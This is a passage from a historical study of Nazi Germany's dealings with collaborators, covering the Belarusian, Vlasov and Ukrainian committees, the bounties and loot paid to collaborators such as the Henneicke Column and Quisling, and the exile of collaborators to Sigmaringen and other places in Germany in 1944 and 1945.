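Wilhelm Kube, who had dismissed the Belarusian nationalist Ivan Yermachenka, died in September 1943 when a bomb went off under his bed. His successor in Minsk, the SS general Curt von Gottberg, was known for brutal operations against partisans. By then partisans controlled much of the Belarusian countryside, and Gottberg wanted Belarusians to fight them.

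In December he created the Belarusian Central Council under Radaslau Astrouski. belarusenc.by's *Belarusian Central Council (Rada)* (2025), an entry in a Belarusian state encyclopedia, calls it a "puppet pro-Fascist regime" in its title, but more usefully describes it as an advisory body under the German general commissariat. It had fourteen members and thirteen departments, of which the one for military affairs mattered most to the Germans. In March 1944 the council called up men for a Belarusian Home Defence, and more than 20,000 reported.

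The council did not become a government while Germany held Belarus. On 27 June 1944, five days into the Soviet offensive, the Germans let it hold a national congress in Minsk, which declared the council the only lawful representative of the Belarusian people. The Red Army took the city on 3 July. Astrouski and his colleagues left for Germany.

### Vlasov, 1942 to 1945

Russian nationalists could expect the least from Hitler, who wanted their country for German settlement. But Russians were the largest group of prisoners and deserters in German hands, and some German officers thought the war could not be won without them. One official in Rosenberg's ministry wrote that Germany should find a Russian de Gaulle among the captured generals.

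On 12 July 1942 the Germans captured Andrei Vlasov, the Soviet general who had helped to defend Moscow and then lost an army in the swamps south of Leningrad. Andreyev's *Vlasov and the Russian Liberation Movement* (1987) describes how Vlasov and another prisoner soon wrote to the German authorities proposing a Russian national army. Exclamation marks in the margin suggest that the German who read the letter found the idea incomprehensible.

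The army's propaganda department asked Vlasov only to sign a leaflet calling on Soviet soldiers to desert. He refused, but signed one without that appeal, and it came out on 10 September. The department then issued a very similar leaflet, without his signature, that soldiers could use as a pass through the German lines.

At the end of December Vlasov signed a political programme, the Smolensk Declaration, as chairman of a "Russian Committee". It said that Germany had no designs on the Russian people's living space or political freedom, though Hitler had designs on both. The committee barely existed, and the Germans did not let its members travel to Smolensk. Rosenberg allowed the text only as propaganda for the Soviet side of the front, but Captain Wilfried Strik-Strikfeldt, a Baltic German who had become Vlasov's closest supporter, arranged for a pilot to drop it on the German side as if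 by mistake. Many people then wrote to Smolensk or went there to find the committee.

Strik-Strikfeldt and his colleagues hoped that popular enthusiasm would force Hitler to change his policy, so they sent Vlasov on two speaking tours of the occupied territories in the spring of 1943. Both times he objected that he had nothing to offer his listeners, and Andreyev thinks he gave way the second time only under threats. He drew large crowds and told them that Russia would not accept foreign rule. In one speech he said that the Russians were Germany's guests for now but would one day receive the Germans as honoured guests. Himmler was furious that a "subhuman" had invited Germans anywhere, and reported the remark to Hitler. Keitel then ordered Vlasov back to a prison camp and allowed his name to be used only for propaganda.

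On 8 June 1943, Hitler told his generals why he opposed raising a Russian army. In the stenographer's record, *Extract from notes of a conference of Hitler, Keitel, and Zeitzler* (1943), he calls such an army "a phantom of the first order" and says he would rather have Russians work in Germany so that he could release Germans for the front. He was worried about coal. Germany had already lost Stalingrad and North Africa, but the shortage of men alone did not change his mind, and it made him want Russian labour more.

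Vlasov spent the next year under loose house arrest in a Berlin suburb instead of returning to the camp. He had never received a promise from anyone who could keep it, but Andreyev gives a good reason why he believed he might get one. In the Soviet Union nobody criticised official policy without permission from above, so when German officers openly criticised German policy, he assumed it was about to change.

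Himmler revived the project. In mid-September 1944, with the Red Army in Poland and at the edge of East Prussia, he met Vlasov and agreed to a Committee for the Liberation of the Peoples of Russia and an army. The committee first met in Prague on 14 November, when Germany no longer held any Russian territory. Its *Manifesto* (1944) set out three aims: to overthrow Stalin, to make "an honorable peace with Germany" and to create a new political system without Bolsheviks or exploiters. Its fourteen principles included private land for the peasants, free speech and the right of all the peoples of Russia to independence. The committee made these commitments, and the document contained no German promise about Russia's borders or government.

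Vlasov's programme won little support from the people he needed. Russia Abroad's *KONR*, a history of Russian volunteers on the German side, says that most of the old émigrés opposed him and called the programme "Bolshevistic" because it kept the gains of the 1917 revolution. Another article on Weapons and Warfare reports that Ukrainian, Belarusian, Georgian and Cossack leaders refused to join, despite threats from Himmler.

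According to the same article, the Germans planned five divisions for Vlasov but gave him only two. The German army began forming the first on 1 December 1944 and the second in January 1945, and he took command of both on 28 January. The second never reached full strength. Most of the other Russians in German service stayed in units under German command. The first division fought the Red Army once, on the Oder in April. In May it marched to Prague and helped the Czech rising against the Germans. Soviet troops captured Vlasov a few days later, and a Soviet court had him hanged in 1946.

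Historians still argue about whether Vlasov could have done more with the opportunity he was given. Psarev (2022), in *Sources on the History of General A. A. Vlasov*, points out that a member of his secretariat spent two days burning the committee's papers before it left Berlin, so much of what is known comes from memoirs by German officers of Russian origin who had worked with him and wanted to justify that work. One of them, Sergei Fröhlich, blamed Vlasov's failure to use the divisions more on his character than on the military situation. That judgment seems harsh, since Vlasov received his first troops only three months before Germany surrendered.

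### The Ukrainian committee, March 1945

Germany had been granting Ukrainians recognition in small steps. In April 1943 the Germans announced an SS division to be recruited in Galicia, and many more men volunteered than it could take. Himmler insisted on calling them Galicians and forbade the word "Ukrainian". The SS added it to the division's name in November 1944, after the Red Army had taken Galicia.

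In late September 1944 the Germans also released Stepan Bandera, after more than three years in custody. They hoped he would bring them the cooperation of the Ukrainian partisans, now fighting behind Soviet lines. The Germans did not recognise the state he had refused to renounce in 1941. They released Melnyk a few weeks later.

Himmler wanted the Ukrainians in Vlasov's committee, but they would not serve under a Russian. They formed their own Ukrainian National Committee under General Pavlo Shandruk, a veteran of the war of independence. According to the Encyclopedia of Ukraine, Rosenberg recognized it as the sole political representative of the Ukrainians on 12 March 1945. He also agreed that it could represent all the Ukrainian units in the German forces. On 25 April, two weeks before the surrender, the Galician division swore loyalty to the Ukrainian people and became the first division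 of a Ukrainian National Army.

Ukrainian nationalists had been asking Germany for that army since 1941. Rosenberg, the minister for the occupied territories, granted it after Germany had lost those territories. Germany now had two committees under its protection, and the one in Prague had claimed to speak for every people of the Soviet Union, including Ukrainians. Neither committee had any territory to govern, so Germany did not have to choose between them.

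### What Germany granted while it still held the land

The cases of 1944 and 1945 suggest that Germany recognised national movements in the East only once it could no longer give them a country. Latvia is a partial exception, because Germany still held Courland, the western part of the country, when it let a Latvian National Committee form in Potsdam under Bangerskis in February 1945. But the German army continued to run Courland until it surrendered.

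Two earlier cases fit this explanation less well, because the German army granted real power over territory while it still expected to win. In the autumn of 1942, at the height of the German advance, the army set up a self-governing Cossack district in the Kuban with about 160,000 inhabitants. Ratushnyak and Verardo find that it restored almost all of the traditional system of elected chiefs, or atamans. The Germans also dissolved the collective farms there, which they refused to do in Ukraine. In the Lokot area, near Bryansk, the army let Bronislav Kaminsky rule a region of Russia as a kind of warlord, with his own brigade and German weapons.

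Germany did not recognize these groups as nations. Local commanders made these arrangements because they were short of troops to guard the rear, and could cancel them without asking anyone in Berlin. The Kuban district had to supply soldiers and disappeared with the German retreat a few months later. The SS shot Kaminsky in 1944, after part of his brigade had helped to put down the Warsaw rising.

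Need made the Germans more generous as early as 1942, but only with local power that they could take back. Koch and Göring objected to a state or national government because it would have had a claim on the grain, labour and land they wanted for Germany. By the end of 1944 Koch had no Ukraine left to exploit, and Himmler still needed men for his divisions. The loss of the territory probably did as much as the shortage of soldiers to end that objection.

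## What individual collaborators were paid, 1940 to 1944

Germany often rewarded individual collaborators, and these rewards did not need Hitler's approval. A man who joined the auxiliary police in 1941 could expect wages, food and a uniform fairly soon, while Ukrainian nationalists waited until March 1945 for Germany to recognise their committee. Germany seldom paid for individual rewards with its own money. The cost usually fell on the occupied country's treasury or on the people the collaborators had robbed.

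### Wages, rations and farms in the East

By the end of 1942 about 300,000 local men were serving in the auxiliary police in the occupied Soviet territories. Their wages bought little, because food on the open market cost many times the official price. Rations and boots mattered more in towns where the Germans were letting civilians go hungry. Policemen could also usually avoid labour service in Germany, and many added to their pay by looting. The Germans did not always keep even to these terms, as the men of the Ukrainian battalion in Belarus complained in 1942.

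Foreign volunteers in the Waffen-SS drew the same basic pay as German soldiers. A private received about one Reichsmark a day, plus another at the front. A French prisoner of war working in Germany kept 70 pfennigs a day, so the pay alone was little reason to risk one's life. Allowances for wives and children were probably a stronger attraction, and the SS opened welfare offices in the "Germanic" countries to look after volunteers' families.

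SS recruiters also talked of farms that volunteers would receive in the conquered East after the victory. Some Dutch civilians went east during the war. Rost van Tonningen, Mussert's rival in the NSB, headed the Netherlands East Company, founded in 1942 to settle Dutch farmers and craftsmen in Ukraine and the Baltic countries. Only a few hundred farmers went, to work land that belonged to other people, and the Red Army's advance ended the scheme.

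### The Henneicke Column

The best-documented private reward is the bounty that the German security police in the Netherlands paid for Jews in hiding. In March 1943 they estimated that about 25,000 Jews had fled or gone into hiding. TracesOfWar's *Column Henneicke* describes how Wilhelm Harster, the head of the security police, and two colleagues then set a premium of 7.50 guilders for each person caught. They could double it if the person had broken other regulations. They also set aside a large budget for informants. Policemen in the Amsterdam bureau for Jewish affairs and civilian employees of the German office that organised the deportations could claim the premium. According to Joods Monument's *Kopgeld*, private individuals used the scheme too.

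The most successful hunters began as clerks in a branch of the deportation office that listed the contents of Jewish homes, down to the teacups and letter openers, before a removal firm emptied them. One of the branch's departments looked for valuables that Jews had left with friends and neighbours. Nearly all of the department's staff came through the labour exchange, and they had to belong to the NSB. So much disappeared before the removal vans arrived that the Germans replaced the department's head, Harmans, with Willem Henneicke, a 33-year-old former car mechanic with contacts in the underworld. The Los Angeles Times' *Nazis Paid Bounty Hunters to Turn In Jews, Book Says* reports that Henneicke had himself been trafficking in stolen Jewish property.

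Once the bounty came in, Henneicke's men turned from looking for goods to looking for people. They posed as friends or relatives of their targets, and used papers taken from one captive to find the next. They knocked out David Sanders's teeth to make him say where his children were. They travelled for days to seize a small girl, Floortje Citroen, whom the Germans later murdered at Sobibor. Philip Plas was four when the Column handed him over. The journalist Ad van Liempt recounts in Nationaal Archief's *Op zoveel ellende was ik niet voorbereid* that Plas survived because nurses pretended he had an infectious disease and had him moved to a hospital, from which the resistance abducted him.

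Van Liempt's book on the Column, published in Dutch in 2002, estimated that the Column had 8,000 to 9,000 victims, about three times earlier estimates. Most accounts now give about 8,500 from March to September or October 1943. The group's size is less certain. The Los Angeles Times gives 54 men, while TweedeWereldoorlog.nl's *Betrayer's Bounty* counts 25 full-time employees and about as many helpers. A later researcher, Pinchas Bar Efrat, found as many as 80 bounty hunters, according to The Times of Israel's *Dutch bounty hunters preyed on Jews during Holocaust, study shows*.

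These figures allow a rough estimate of what a member earned. At 7.50 guilders per person, the payments for 8,500 people totalled 63,750 guilders. Divided equally among 54 men over about 29 weeks, that comes to some 40 guilders a week per man. Van Liempt gives a basic wage of about 15 guilders a week, which brings the total to about 55. An unskilled Dutch labourer earned roughly 25 guilders for a full week's work at the time, so an average member of the Column made about twice as much. The men did not share the money equally, and a full-time hunter with good informants could have made far more.

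The Times of Israel equates a bounty of five guilders with a week's pay for an unskilled labourer. If the Column's basic wage was 15 guilders, that cannot be right unless the Germans paid these men three times the going rate before bounties. Bar Efrat found that the bounty started at five guilders, rose to 7.50 and reached 40 towards the end of the war, which would have been too late for most of the Column's arrests.

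It is also unclear how often the Column received the doubled rate of 15 guilders. In principle it could have claimed this for most of its victims, since anyone in hiding had broken German regulations. But a surviving receipt records five people at the ordinary rate, and the Germans often did not register the Column's captives as offenders.

Wages and bounties were only part of the men's income. They stole from the people they arrested, and TracesOfWar notes that men who had been living on unemployment benefit soon became fairly prosperous. Van Liempt thinks they acted out of both greed and hatred of Jews. They knew that the people they caught would probably die.

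The bounties for capturing Jews cost Germany nothing. Grabowski (2008), in *Ad van Liempt, Hitler's Bounty Hunters. The Betrayal of the Jews*, notes that they came from a special fund of money already taken from Jews.

### Homes and furniture

Collaborators who hoped to profit from Jewish property had to compete with the Germans for it. In the Netherlands, decrees of August 1941 and May 1942 forced Jews to declare their possessions and hand them over to Lippmann, Rosenthal & Co., an Amsterdam bank that the Germans had turned into a collecting office. After Jews were deported, the firm of NSB member Abraham Puls cleared their homes. Puls earned removal fees and became so notorious that the Dutch used his name as a verb for stealing. Most of the furniture went to Germany, where the authorities gave it to bombed-out families and offices.

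By the summer of 1944, Alfred Rosenberg's organisation had emptied nearly 70,000 homes in France, Belgium and the Netherlands, about 38,000 of them in Paris. Local helpers kept what they could carry off before the inventory, or bought what the Germans did not want.

Collaborators gained more where their own government controlled the confiscations, as in Slovakia. In France, Vichy appointed temporary administrators to sell or close Jewish businesses, and began about 50,000 proceedings against firms and buildings. The administrators took their fees from the property they were disposing of. Someone with the right connections could be appointed to run a shop for months at its owner's expense and then help choose the buyer.

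### Newspapers and parties in Paris

The Paris collaborationists received German money and favours long before they got seats in the French government at the end of 1943. Abetz's embassy supported the Rassemblement National Populaire, which Marcel Déat founded in early 1941, and other German offices backed Jacques Doriot's rival Parti Populaire Français. Supporting both parties kept either from becoming strong enough to demand power. Doriot also took money from Vichy, which wanted some influence over him.

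Jean Luchaire did particularly well out of the occupation. He had known Abetz since about 1930, and Abetz had married his secretary. In November 1940 Luchaire launched a daily, *Les Nouveaux Temps*, with the embassy's support, and he later headed the association of the Paris press. He lived extravagantly but was usually short of money. Editors depended on the Germans for subsidies, permission to publish and their allotment of paper. By 1944 a German businessman, Gerhard Hibbelen, controlled nearly half of the Paris press through a group of companies.

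Germany could easily afford these payments because France was paying it far more each day than the occupying troops cost. The German agencies in Paris had enough francs to fund newspapers and parties and to buy black-market goods. French taxes could therefore finance newspapers that attacked the French government for not collaborating enough.

Even a modest subsidy could make a small movement dependent on Germany. The Breton National Party could complain about German policy, but it could not break with Germany and still pay its staff, because most of its money came from there.

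### The Bonny and Lafont gang

Henri Lafont, born Henri Chamberlin, was a petty criminal from a poor Paris family who had been in and out of prison since his teens. In the summer of 1940 he began working for the Abwehr, which was buying scarce goods all over France, and he proved very good at finding them. The Germans let him recruit criminals from Fresnes prison, outside Paris, and he moved his gang into 93 rue Lauriston, in one of the city's richest districts. In 1942 Pierre Bonny, a famous police inspector of the early 1930s whom the force had dismissed for corruption, joined the gang and brought some order to its files and interrogations.

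The gang's members carried German police papers, which let them enter the home of a Jew, a hoarder or a rival black-market trader and seize gold, jewellery or currency. The owner had nobody to complain to. The gang kept part of the loot and sold much of it to German buyers, who paid in francs from the occupation account, which the French treasury funded. In return, the gang hunted members of the resistance and tortured them in the rue Lauriston.

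Lafont received German citizenship and an SS officer's rank. Politicians, actresses and journalists came to his lavish parties. Several women around the gang, some former actresses or models, used its protection to make their own fortunes from the black market and confiscated Jewish property. In 1944 Lafont raised a brigade of North Africans to fight the resistance in south-western France, where the brigade looted and murdered. One of its officers was Alexandre Villaplane, who had captained the French football team at the 1930 World Cup. A firing squad shot Lafont, Bonny and Villaplane in December 1944.

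No reliable total exists for what the gang took. Its members had good reason to hide their gains from the Germans, the French courts and one another. Pierre Loutrel, another leading member, saw that Germany was losing, joined the resistance and became France's most wanted bank robber after the liberation.

Dries Riphagen, an Amsterdam gangster, had similar protection. He won the trust of Jews by offering to look after their jewellery until the end of the war, and then told the German security service where they were hiding. After the liberation he faked his death and escaped abroad. He died in Switzerland in 1973.

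### Releases and exemptions

A favour could be worth more than money. People who wanted a relative out of a German prison went to Lafont as well as to the embassy, and he sometimes arranged a release, for a fee or to gain influential friends. Dutch detectives in Utrecht, loosely supervised by the Germans, let many of the Jews they were meant to arrest go, some for payment and some for nothing.

The fashion designer Gabrielle Chanel wanted Germany to release her nephew, André Palasse, a prisoner of war. Louis de Vaufreland, a Frenchman who worked for the Abwehr, offered to help, and in August 1941 she travelled to Madrid with him. Palasse came home that year, a better result for one family than most of Vichy's negotiations over prisoners produced. It is uncertain what Chanel did for the Abwehr on the journey, and she may have contributed little more than her name and connections.

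Exemption from labour service became one of the most useful favours after 1942. Young Frenchmen could avoid compulsory work in Germany by joining the Milice, the paramilitary police force that Vichy created in January 1943, and some joined mainly for that reason. Sauckel still demanded a fixed number of workers, so each exemption made it more likely that someone else would be sent.

There were smaller privileges as well. When the Germans confiscated radios in Norway in 1941, members of Quisling's party could keep theirs.

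### Quisling's villa and his accounts

Quisling lived better than any of the volunteers he recruited. He and his wife Maria lived in Villa Grande, a large state-owned mansion outside central Oslo that workmen finished for them. Quisling renamed it Gimle, after the home of the gods who survive the end of the world in Norse mythology.

When Quisling's trial resumed on 23 August 1945, the judge produced accounts of his spending since 1942. According to Papers Past's *Quisling's Pay*, a press report from the trial, he had used 11 million kroner himself and granted 50 million to friends and members of his party. Asked about his salary, Quisling at first avoided the question, then said he had received about half as much as the King and insisted that the money was for expenses. He also claimed to have saved Norway hundreds of millions of kroner, including 260 million that he had kept from the Germans.

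The 61 million kroner came from Norwegian funds. That was a large sum for one man and his party, but the German occupiers drew as much from the Bank of Norway in about nine days.

The court convicted Quisling of embezzlement and theft as well as treason and murder. According to Henningsen, it confiscated 1,040,000 kroner, less than a tenth of the 11 million he had supposedly used himself. Most of that had probably been spent on the upkeep of his residences, staff and official life. Quisling denied ever receiving money from the Germans, although documents from Rosenberg's office recorded the payments agreed in early 1940.

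Some of the property in Quisling's homes had belonged to murdered Jews. According to NewsinEnglish.no (2017), the researcher Stenseth traced goods from the Watchman family's home to either Villa Grande or Quisling's holiday house in Asker. She believes that Quisling ordered one of his assistants, Hans Næss, to organise the plundering of the family's home and business, and that Quisling must have known the owners would never return. The movement of the goods is easier to prove than what he knew. In 1945 the court found him merely negligent over the persecution of the Jews, but Henningsen concludes from later research that he lied when he denied all knowledge of the deportations.

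JTA's *High Officials of Quisling Government Charged with Stealing Millions in Jewish Property* (1944) relayed a Stockholm newspaper's accusation, made that April, that Quisling's officials had distributed furniture, furs and clothes from Jewish homes among their acquaintances and that his state police had stolen whatever they could find. A wartime report from a neutral capital needs some caution, but the goods in Quisling's own houses make this one more believable. The Norwegian authorities kept most of the proceeds from Jewish estates, while the Germans took gold, silver and watches.

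### Gaps in the trial records

Much of the evidence about private rewards comes from prosecutions after the war, in which defendants had good reason to lie about money. If a bounty hunter admitted taking 7.50 guilders a head, he revealed his greed and helped the court count his victims. Members of the Henneicke Column therefore denied in court that they had received any premiums, according to OpenCourser's description of van Liempt's book *Hitler's Bounty Hunters*. Van Liempt was able to show that they had, partly because a few receipts survived, though most had been destroyed.

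The Dutch authorities opened the Column's files to historians only in 2002. The Los Angeles Times reported that van Liempt had studied 450,000 prosecution files, but he spent 36 days in the archive, so that number must be the size of the whole collection. Grabowski mainly criticizes the book for relying too heavily on these files and not drawing on other wartime and later records. This matters for the estimate of earnings because investigators wanted to know who had arrested whom and had less reason to reconstruct each man's weekly income.

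Prosecutors also concentrated on certain kinds of people. Bovenkerk's *The other side of the Anne Frank story* points out that Dutch civil servants, many policemen and the train conductors who helped with the deportations mostly escaped punishment. The Amsterdam police arrested about 6,000 Jews, almost as many as the Column, while drawing ordinary salaries. Relying only on the trials of bounty hunters would therefore lead to an overestimate of how much the Germans had to pay for such help.

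In Norway the police captured the complete membership index of Nasjonal Samling, and the authorities charged more than 51,000 members. The records therefore show who joined the party much better than they show what members gained from it. In 1946 and 1948, courts acquitted Knut Rød, the police inspector who had organised the deportation of Oslo's Jews, because he had also helped the resistance. Erik Solem, the judge in Quisling's trial, had been a resistance leader and had drafted guidelines for prosecuting traitors. Quisling's lawyer asked for another judge, but the request was refused. Because of Solem's background, the court's view of Quisling's motives calls for more caution than the sums in Quisling's accounts.

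Statistics can partly make up for these gaps. Survival rates for Jews are available for 306 of the 496 Dutch municipalities where they lived. Fewer survived where a larger share of the local police was pro-German, but survival had no significant relationship with the NSB's share of the 1939 vote, and installing a pro-German mayor made no measurable difference. Pro-German police are measured by the number of policemen dismissed after the war, so the comparison depends on how thorough the purges were. It also includes no figures for pay or bounties. But it suggests that the men with the power to make arrests mattered more than the number of Nazi sympathisers around them, and Harster's premiums rewarded the men who made arrests.

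## Refuge in Germany, 1944 and 1945: Sigmaringen and the other places of exile

As Allied troops advanced from August 1944, collaborators needed to escape more than they needed money or confiscated property. That autumn, tens of thousands of people from France, Belgium and the Netherlands crossed into Germany. The Germans took most of them in, though they wanted the younger men for the SS or the factories, and also brought several people to Germany who had not asked to come.

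### The removal of Pétain and Laval

By August 1944 neither Pétain nor Laval wanted German protection. *Die Trikolore vor Schloß Sigmaringen*, an article by Becker based largely on local archives, describes both men seeking contacts with the Resistance, de Gaulle and the Allies in the hope of surviving politically. Laval was also trying to reconvene the French parliament, which might have kept both de Gaulle and the communists from power. On 17 August Abetz received orders to take the government to Belfort, in eastern France, whether it agreed or not.

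The Germans took Laval from Paris. Pétain, at Vichy, refused to leave until they showed him a written order and threatened to bomb the town. He called in the Swiss envoy as a witness, and on 20 August German troops took him away. From then on Pétain and Laval regarded themselves as prisoners. They stopped governing but refused to resign, which made it hard for Germany to replace them.

In September the Germans moved them on to Sigmaringen, a small town on the Danube with a huge castle. Becker thinks they chose it because it was far from the front and because the security police could easily watch the French in a thinly populated area. The castle's owner, Prince Friedrich of Hohenzollern, was related to the king of Romania, who had just changed sides. The Germans interned the prince's family at Wilflingen, about 15 kilometres away, in a castle belonging to relatives of Claus von Stauffenberg,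 the officer who had tried to kill Hitler in July. HistoryNet dates Pétain's arrival to 8 September, but Becker points out that the prince did not reach Wilflingen until the 9th.

### Brinon's government commission

Ribbentrop wanted a French government that would act, and he chose Fernand de Brinon, a journalist who had represented Vichy in occupied Paris since 1940, to head it. In Brinon's Government Commission for the Defence of National Interests, Marcel Déat was responsible for French workers in Germany, General Eugène Bridoux for the prisoners of war, Joseph Darnand, the head of the Milice, for the armed units, and Jean Luchaire for propaganda. Most of these men had spent years urging Vichy to collaborate more closely, but they got a government of their own only after Germany had lost nearly all of France.

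The Germans gave the commission the outward signs of a state. They declared the castle extraterritorial and let Milice men in blue uniforms guard it. Abetz's embassy moved into an archive building, the Japanese embassy into an inn and Mussolini's consul into a chalet. According to a local diary that Becker uses, the French flag first went up on 17 September. At a ceremony on 1 October that Pétain did not attend, Brinon called him "the only legitimate head of the French state", according to HistoryNet.

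Brinon needed Pétain's approval, because Hitler believed the French would accept only Pétain or someone he had endorsed. Pétain wrote that he had no objection to Brinon continuing his work for interned French civilians, and Brinon presented this as an endorsement of the whole commission. Pétain was furious and forbade Brinon to use his name. Becker concludes that the commission spent most of its time dining, talking and intriguing, and that even the other collaborators in Germany did not accept it as the true government of France.

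About two million French prisoners and workers were in Germany, and they were probably the main practical reason for the commission. Three of its five members were responsible for these people or for the units that might recruit them. A French authority that told them to work hard and enlist would have been useful to Germany if they had listened.

Georges Scapini, Vichy's negotiator on prisoners, refused to serve the government at Sigmaringen. He was arrested in December 1944, and the Hoover Institution gives this refusal as the reason. The French held him for ten months after the war. A court sentenced him in his absence to five years of hard labour in 1949, and a military tribunal acquitted him in 1952.

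The Germans were more patient with the ministers who had come from Vichy and now declined to work. These "sleeping ministers" lived in the castle alongside the active ones. Laval spent part of every morning preparing his defence for a treason trial. Pétain lived on the floor above and used a private lift to avoid meeting Laval.

### The castle and the town

The castle had 38 French residents according to an early list, and 80 according to an official report of 4 November. The German embassy conscripted 53 of the prince's employees to look after them. Pétain had ration cards worth six times the normal allowance, according to HistoryNet, while the refugees in the town lived mostly on potatoes and cabbage.

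HistoryNet puts the French population at 2,000 by late September, in a town of 5,000. Estimates for the whole enclave go as high as 6,000, but these include soldiers, French SS men, prisoners of war and forced labourers. Many refugees slept in schools and gymnasiums. They had left France in summer clothes, and the winter was bitterly cold. Influenza and tuberculosis spread, and many children died. In November the Germans arrested Pétain's physician, Bernard Ménétrel, one of the few French doctors there.

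Another was Louis-Ferdinand Céline, a famous novelist who had published violently antisemitic pamphlets. His novel *D'un château l'autre* (1957) has done more than any history to shape how the French imagine Sigmaringen. The historian Henry Rousso said on television in 1996 that without Céline nobody would talk about the place. Klünemann (2016), in *Nur eine tragikomische Episode?*, complains that readers have mistaken the book for testimony, and notes that Céline said he wrote it because he needed money. *Céline ou la dénarrativisation de l’histoire* (2017) finds that the novel's chronology is scrambled, so it is a poor guide to when anything happened.

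Céline is more believable on overcrowding and disease, which he saw as a doctor, although he had an obvious interest in presenting himself as caring for the sick. He also called the French colony's status half quarantine and half operetta, which fits quite well with the arrangements Becker found in the archives.

The standard history is Rousso's *Pétain et la fin de la collaboration* (1984), first published in 1980 as *Un château en Allemagne*. Klünemann disputes Rousso's claim that the townspeople were resolutely hostile, saying that witnesses in Sigmaringen remembered otherwise. Their memories may have softened with time, and billeting 2,000 foreigners on a town of that size must have caused some resentment. But some locals did get on with the exiles. A woman from Wilflingen, where Laval lived from January 1945, remembered him helping her family muck out the stable and bringing them dandelion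 leaves for salad.

### Doriot's committee

Jacques Doriot, leader of the largest French fascist party, stayed away from Sigmaringen. He turned down the German Foreign Office's offer of the castle at Wilflingen and settled on Mainau, an island in Lake Constance, around the beginning of November with about a hundred followers. The Reich Security Main Office immediately proposed that he form a committee of all the French collaborationist groups and organise resistance to de Gaulle inside France.

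Becker attributes German support for Doriot to Brinon's failure. According to HistoryNet, Ribbentrop had wanted Doriot to succeed Pétain from the start and used the commission as a stopgap until Pétain could be persuaded or replaced. HistoryNet's account fits better with how quickly the security police made their offer, though Brinon's poor results must have helped Doriot's case. Doriot had a disciplined party and had fought in German uniform on the eastern front, while Brinon had hardly any followers of his own. After years of paying rival parties in Paris, the Germans now wanted a single leader who could send men into France.

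They still hoped that Pétain would approve the new alliance. On 23 November Ribbentrop had Ménétrel arrested because he thought the doctor was strengthening Pétain's resistance, but Pétain did not change his mind. Abetz opposed a Doriot government and lost his post about a week later. In January the Germans moved Laval and the inactive ministers to Wilflingen, probably to get them out of the way.

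Doriot announced his French Liberation Committee on 6 January 1945 over his own station, Radio Patrie. Luchaire already ran a station at Sigmaringen called *Ici la France*. According to radiotsf.fr's *This Is France !*, the Germans allowed it an hour and a half each evening, which it filled mostly with recorded music, and few people listened. Luchaire admitted at his trial that he had employed more than 200 people when 15 would have sufficed.

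On 22 February Doriot was driving to a meeting that was to unite his committee with Brinon's commission when aircraft strafed his car and killed him. The planes were most likely Allied, although some writers have suspected the Germans.

### The Charlemagne division

In the summer and autumn of 1944, the SS began to combine its French volunteers into a new division, later named Charlemagne. It needed more men and recruited them from the refugees, mainly from the Milice. According to HistoryNet, Darnand had 10,000 militiamen at Ulm, a figure that probably includes wives and children. The SS took roughly 2,000 of the fit men. Others went to German factories, and Darnand led some to northern Italy to fight partisans.

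Eighty militiamen had been living at Wilflingen before Laval arrived. The village priest wrote that they still spoke of a German victory but seemed privately to fear defeat. Those who had joined the Milice to avoid labour service now had to choose between a German factory and the SS. Becker presumes that the Wilflingen men also went to the SS division Charlemagne. The division had about 7,000 men when it went to Pomerania in February 1945. The Red Army destroyed most of it within weeks, and a few hundred survivors fought in Berlin.

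### April 1945

French troops crossed the Rhine at the end of March, and the refugees in Sigmaringen began leaving for the south. The Milice guards left too, and the town fell into chaos. Laval and the ministers with him left on 20 April. The Germans took Pétain away at four the next morning, and the French army captured the town without a fight on 22 April.

Pétain wanted to go home and defend himself, and the Germans let him cross into Switzerland on 24 April. De Gaulle had mixed feelings about prosecuting him and tried to prevent his return, according to EBSCO. HistoryNet gives the same date for Pétain's surrender to the French, but the chronology in Jackson's book on the trial shows him travelling until the 26th.

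### Dutch and Flemish refugees

On 5 September 1944, a day the Dutch call Mad Tuesday, rumours spread that the Allies were about to liberate the whole country. Tens of thousands of NSB members and their relatives rushed to the railway stations. Mussert stayed in the Netherlands, but roughly 30,000 people reached Germany, most of them women and children. Many passed through Westerbork, the camp from which the Germans had been deporting the Jews of the Netherlands. The German authorities housed the families in barracks, schools, inns and farmhouses in the villages and small towns around Lüneburg.

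The Germans sent most of the Flemish refugees to the same area. Hendrik Elias, the VNV leader, left Belgium on 4 September and settled at Lippstadt, in Westphalia. According to De Wever, Elias promised the Germans that he would stay out of politics and offered to help look after the refugees. His assistants reported from Lüneburg that conditions were very bad and that officials were pressing VNV members to switch to the rival DeVlag. Elias went there to complain, but walked out when a junior official told him that Hitler had made Jef Van de Wiele leader of the Flemings and that he should place himself at Van de Wiele's disposal.

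Van de Wiele set up his leadership at Bad Pyrmont, a spa town near Hanover. DeVlag already had offices all over Germany for Flemish workers, so it was well placed to help people who had lost everything, and it also recruited them. Himmler had ordered a Flemish SS division on 18 September, and Van de Wiele's leadership proclaimed compulsory labour service for young men and women and "youth service" for men of 18 and 19, which made it easy to press them into enlisting. The pressure to enlist varied from camp to camp. The Germans transferred the whole Flemish Guard, an auxiliary unit, to the SS, but several hundred of its men refused to go. A Flemish anti-aircraft brigade avoided transfer because the German air force wanted to keep it.

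Elias said that VNV members could not join the division voluntarily, which De Wever reads as a disguised ban. In November Cyriel Verschaeve, a priest who supported Van de Wiele, complained about Elias to Himmler, who ordered Elias's political elimination. At the end of December a security police officer in Berlin told Elias to work with Van de Wiele or never see Flanders again. Elias refused, and on 9 January 1945 the Gestapo escorted him to a hotel at Hirschegg, in the Alps, where he waited for the end of the war.

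### Bretons, Slovaks and Croats

The men of the Breton unit Bezen Perrot had retreated with the German army, but Germany played no part in their later asylum in Ireland. According to History Ireland's *Irish post-war asylum*, the first Breton nationalist refugee reached Ireland in August 1946, and Célestin Lainé lived there as Neven Henaff. Several members of the unit had been sentenced to death in France for attacking the integrity of the state. *Irish post-war asylum* attributes the asylum more to Catholic sympathy, anti-communism and Dublin's determination to control its own borders than to Celtic solidarity. Ireland probably gave asylum to fewer than a hundred former collaborators and other Axis refugees of all nationalities.

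Shortly before the Red Army took Bratislava on 4 April 1945, Tiso's government left for Kremsmünster, in Upper Austria. It surrendered to an American general on 8 May. Tiso hid in a Bavarian monastery until the Americans found him and handed him over to Czechoslovakia.

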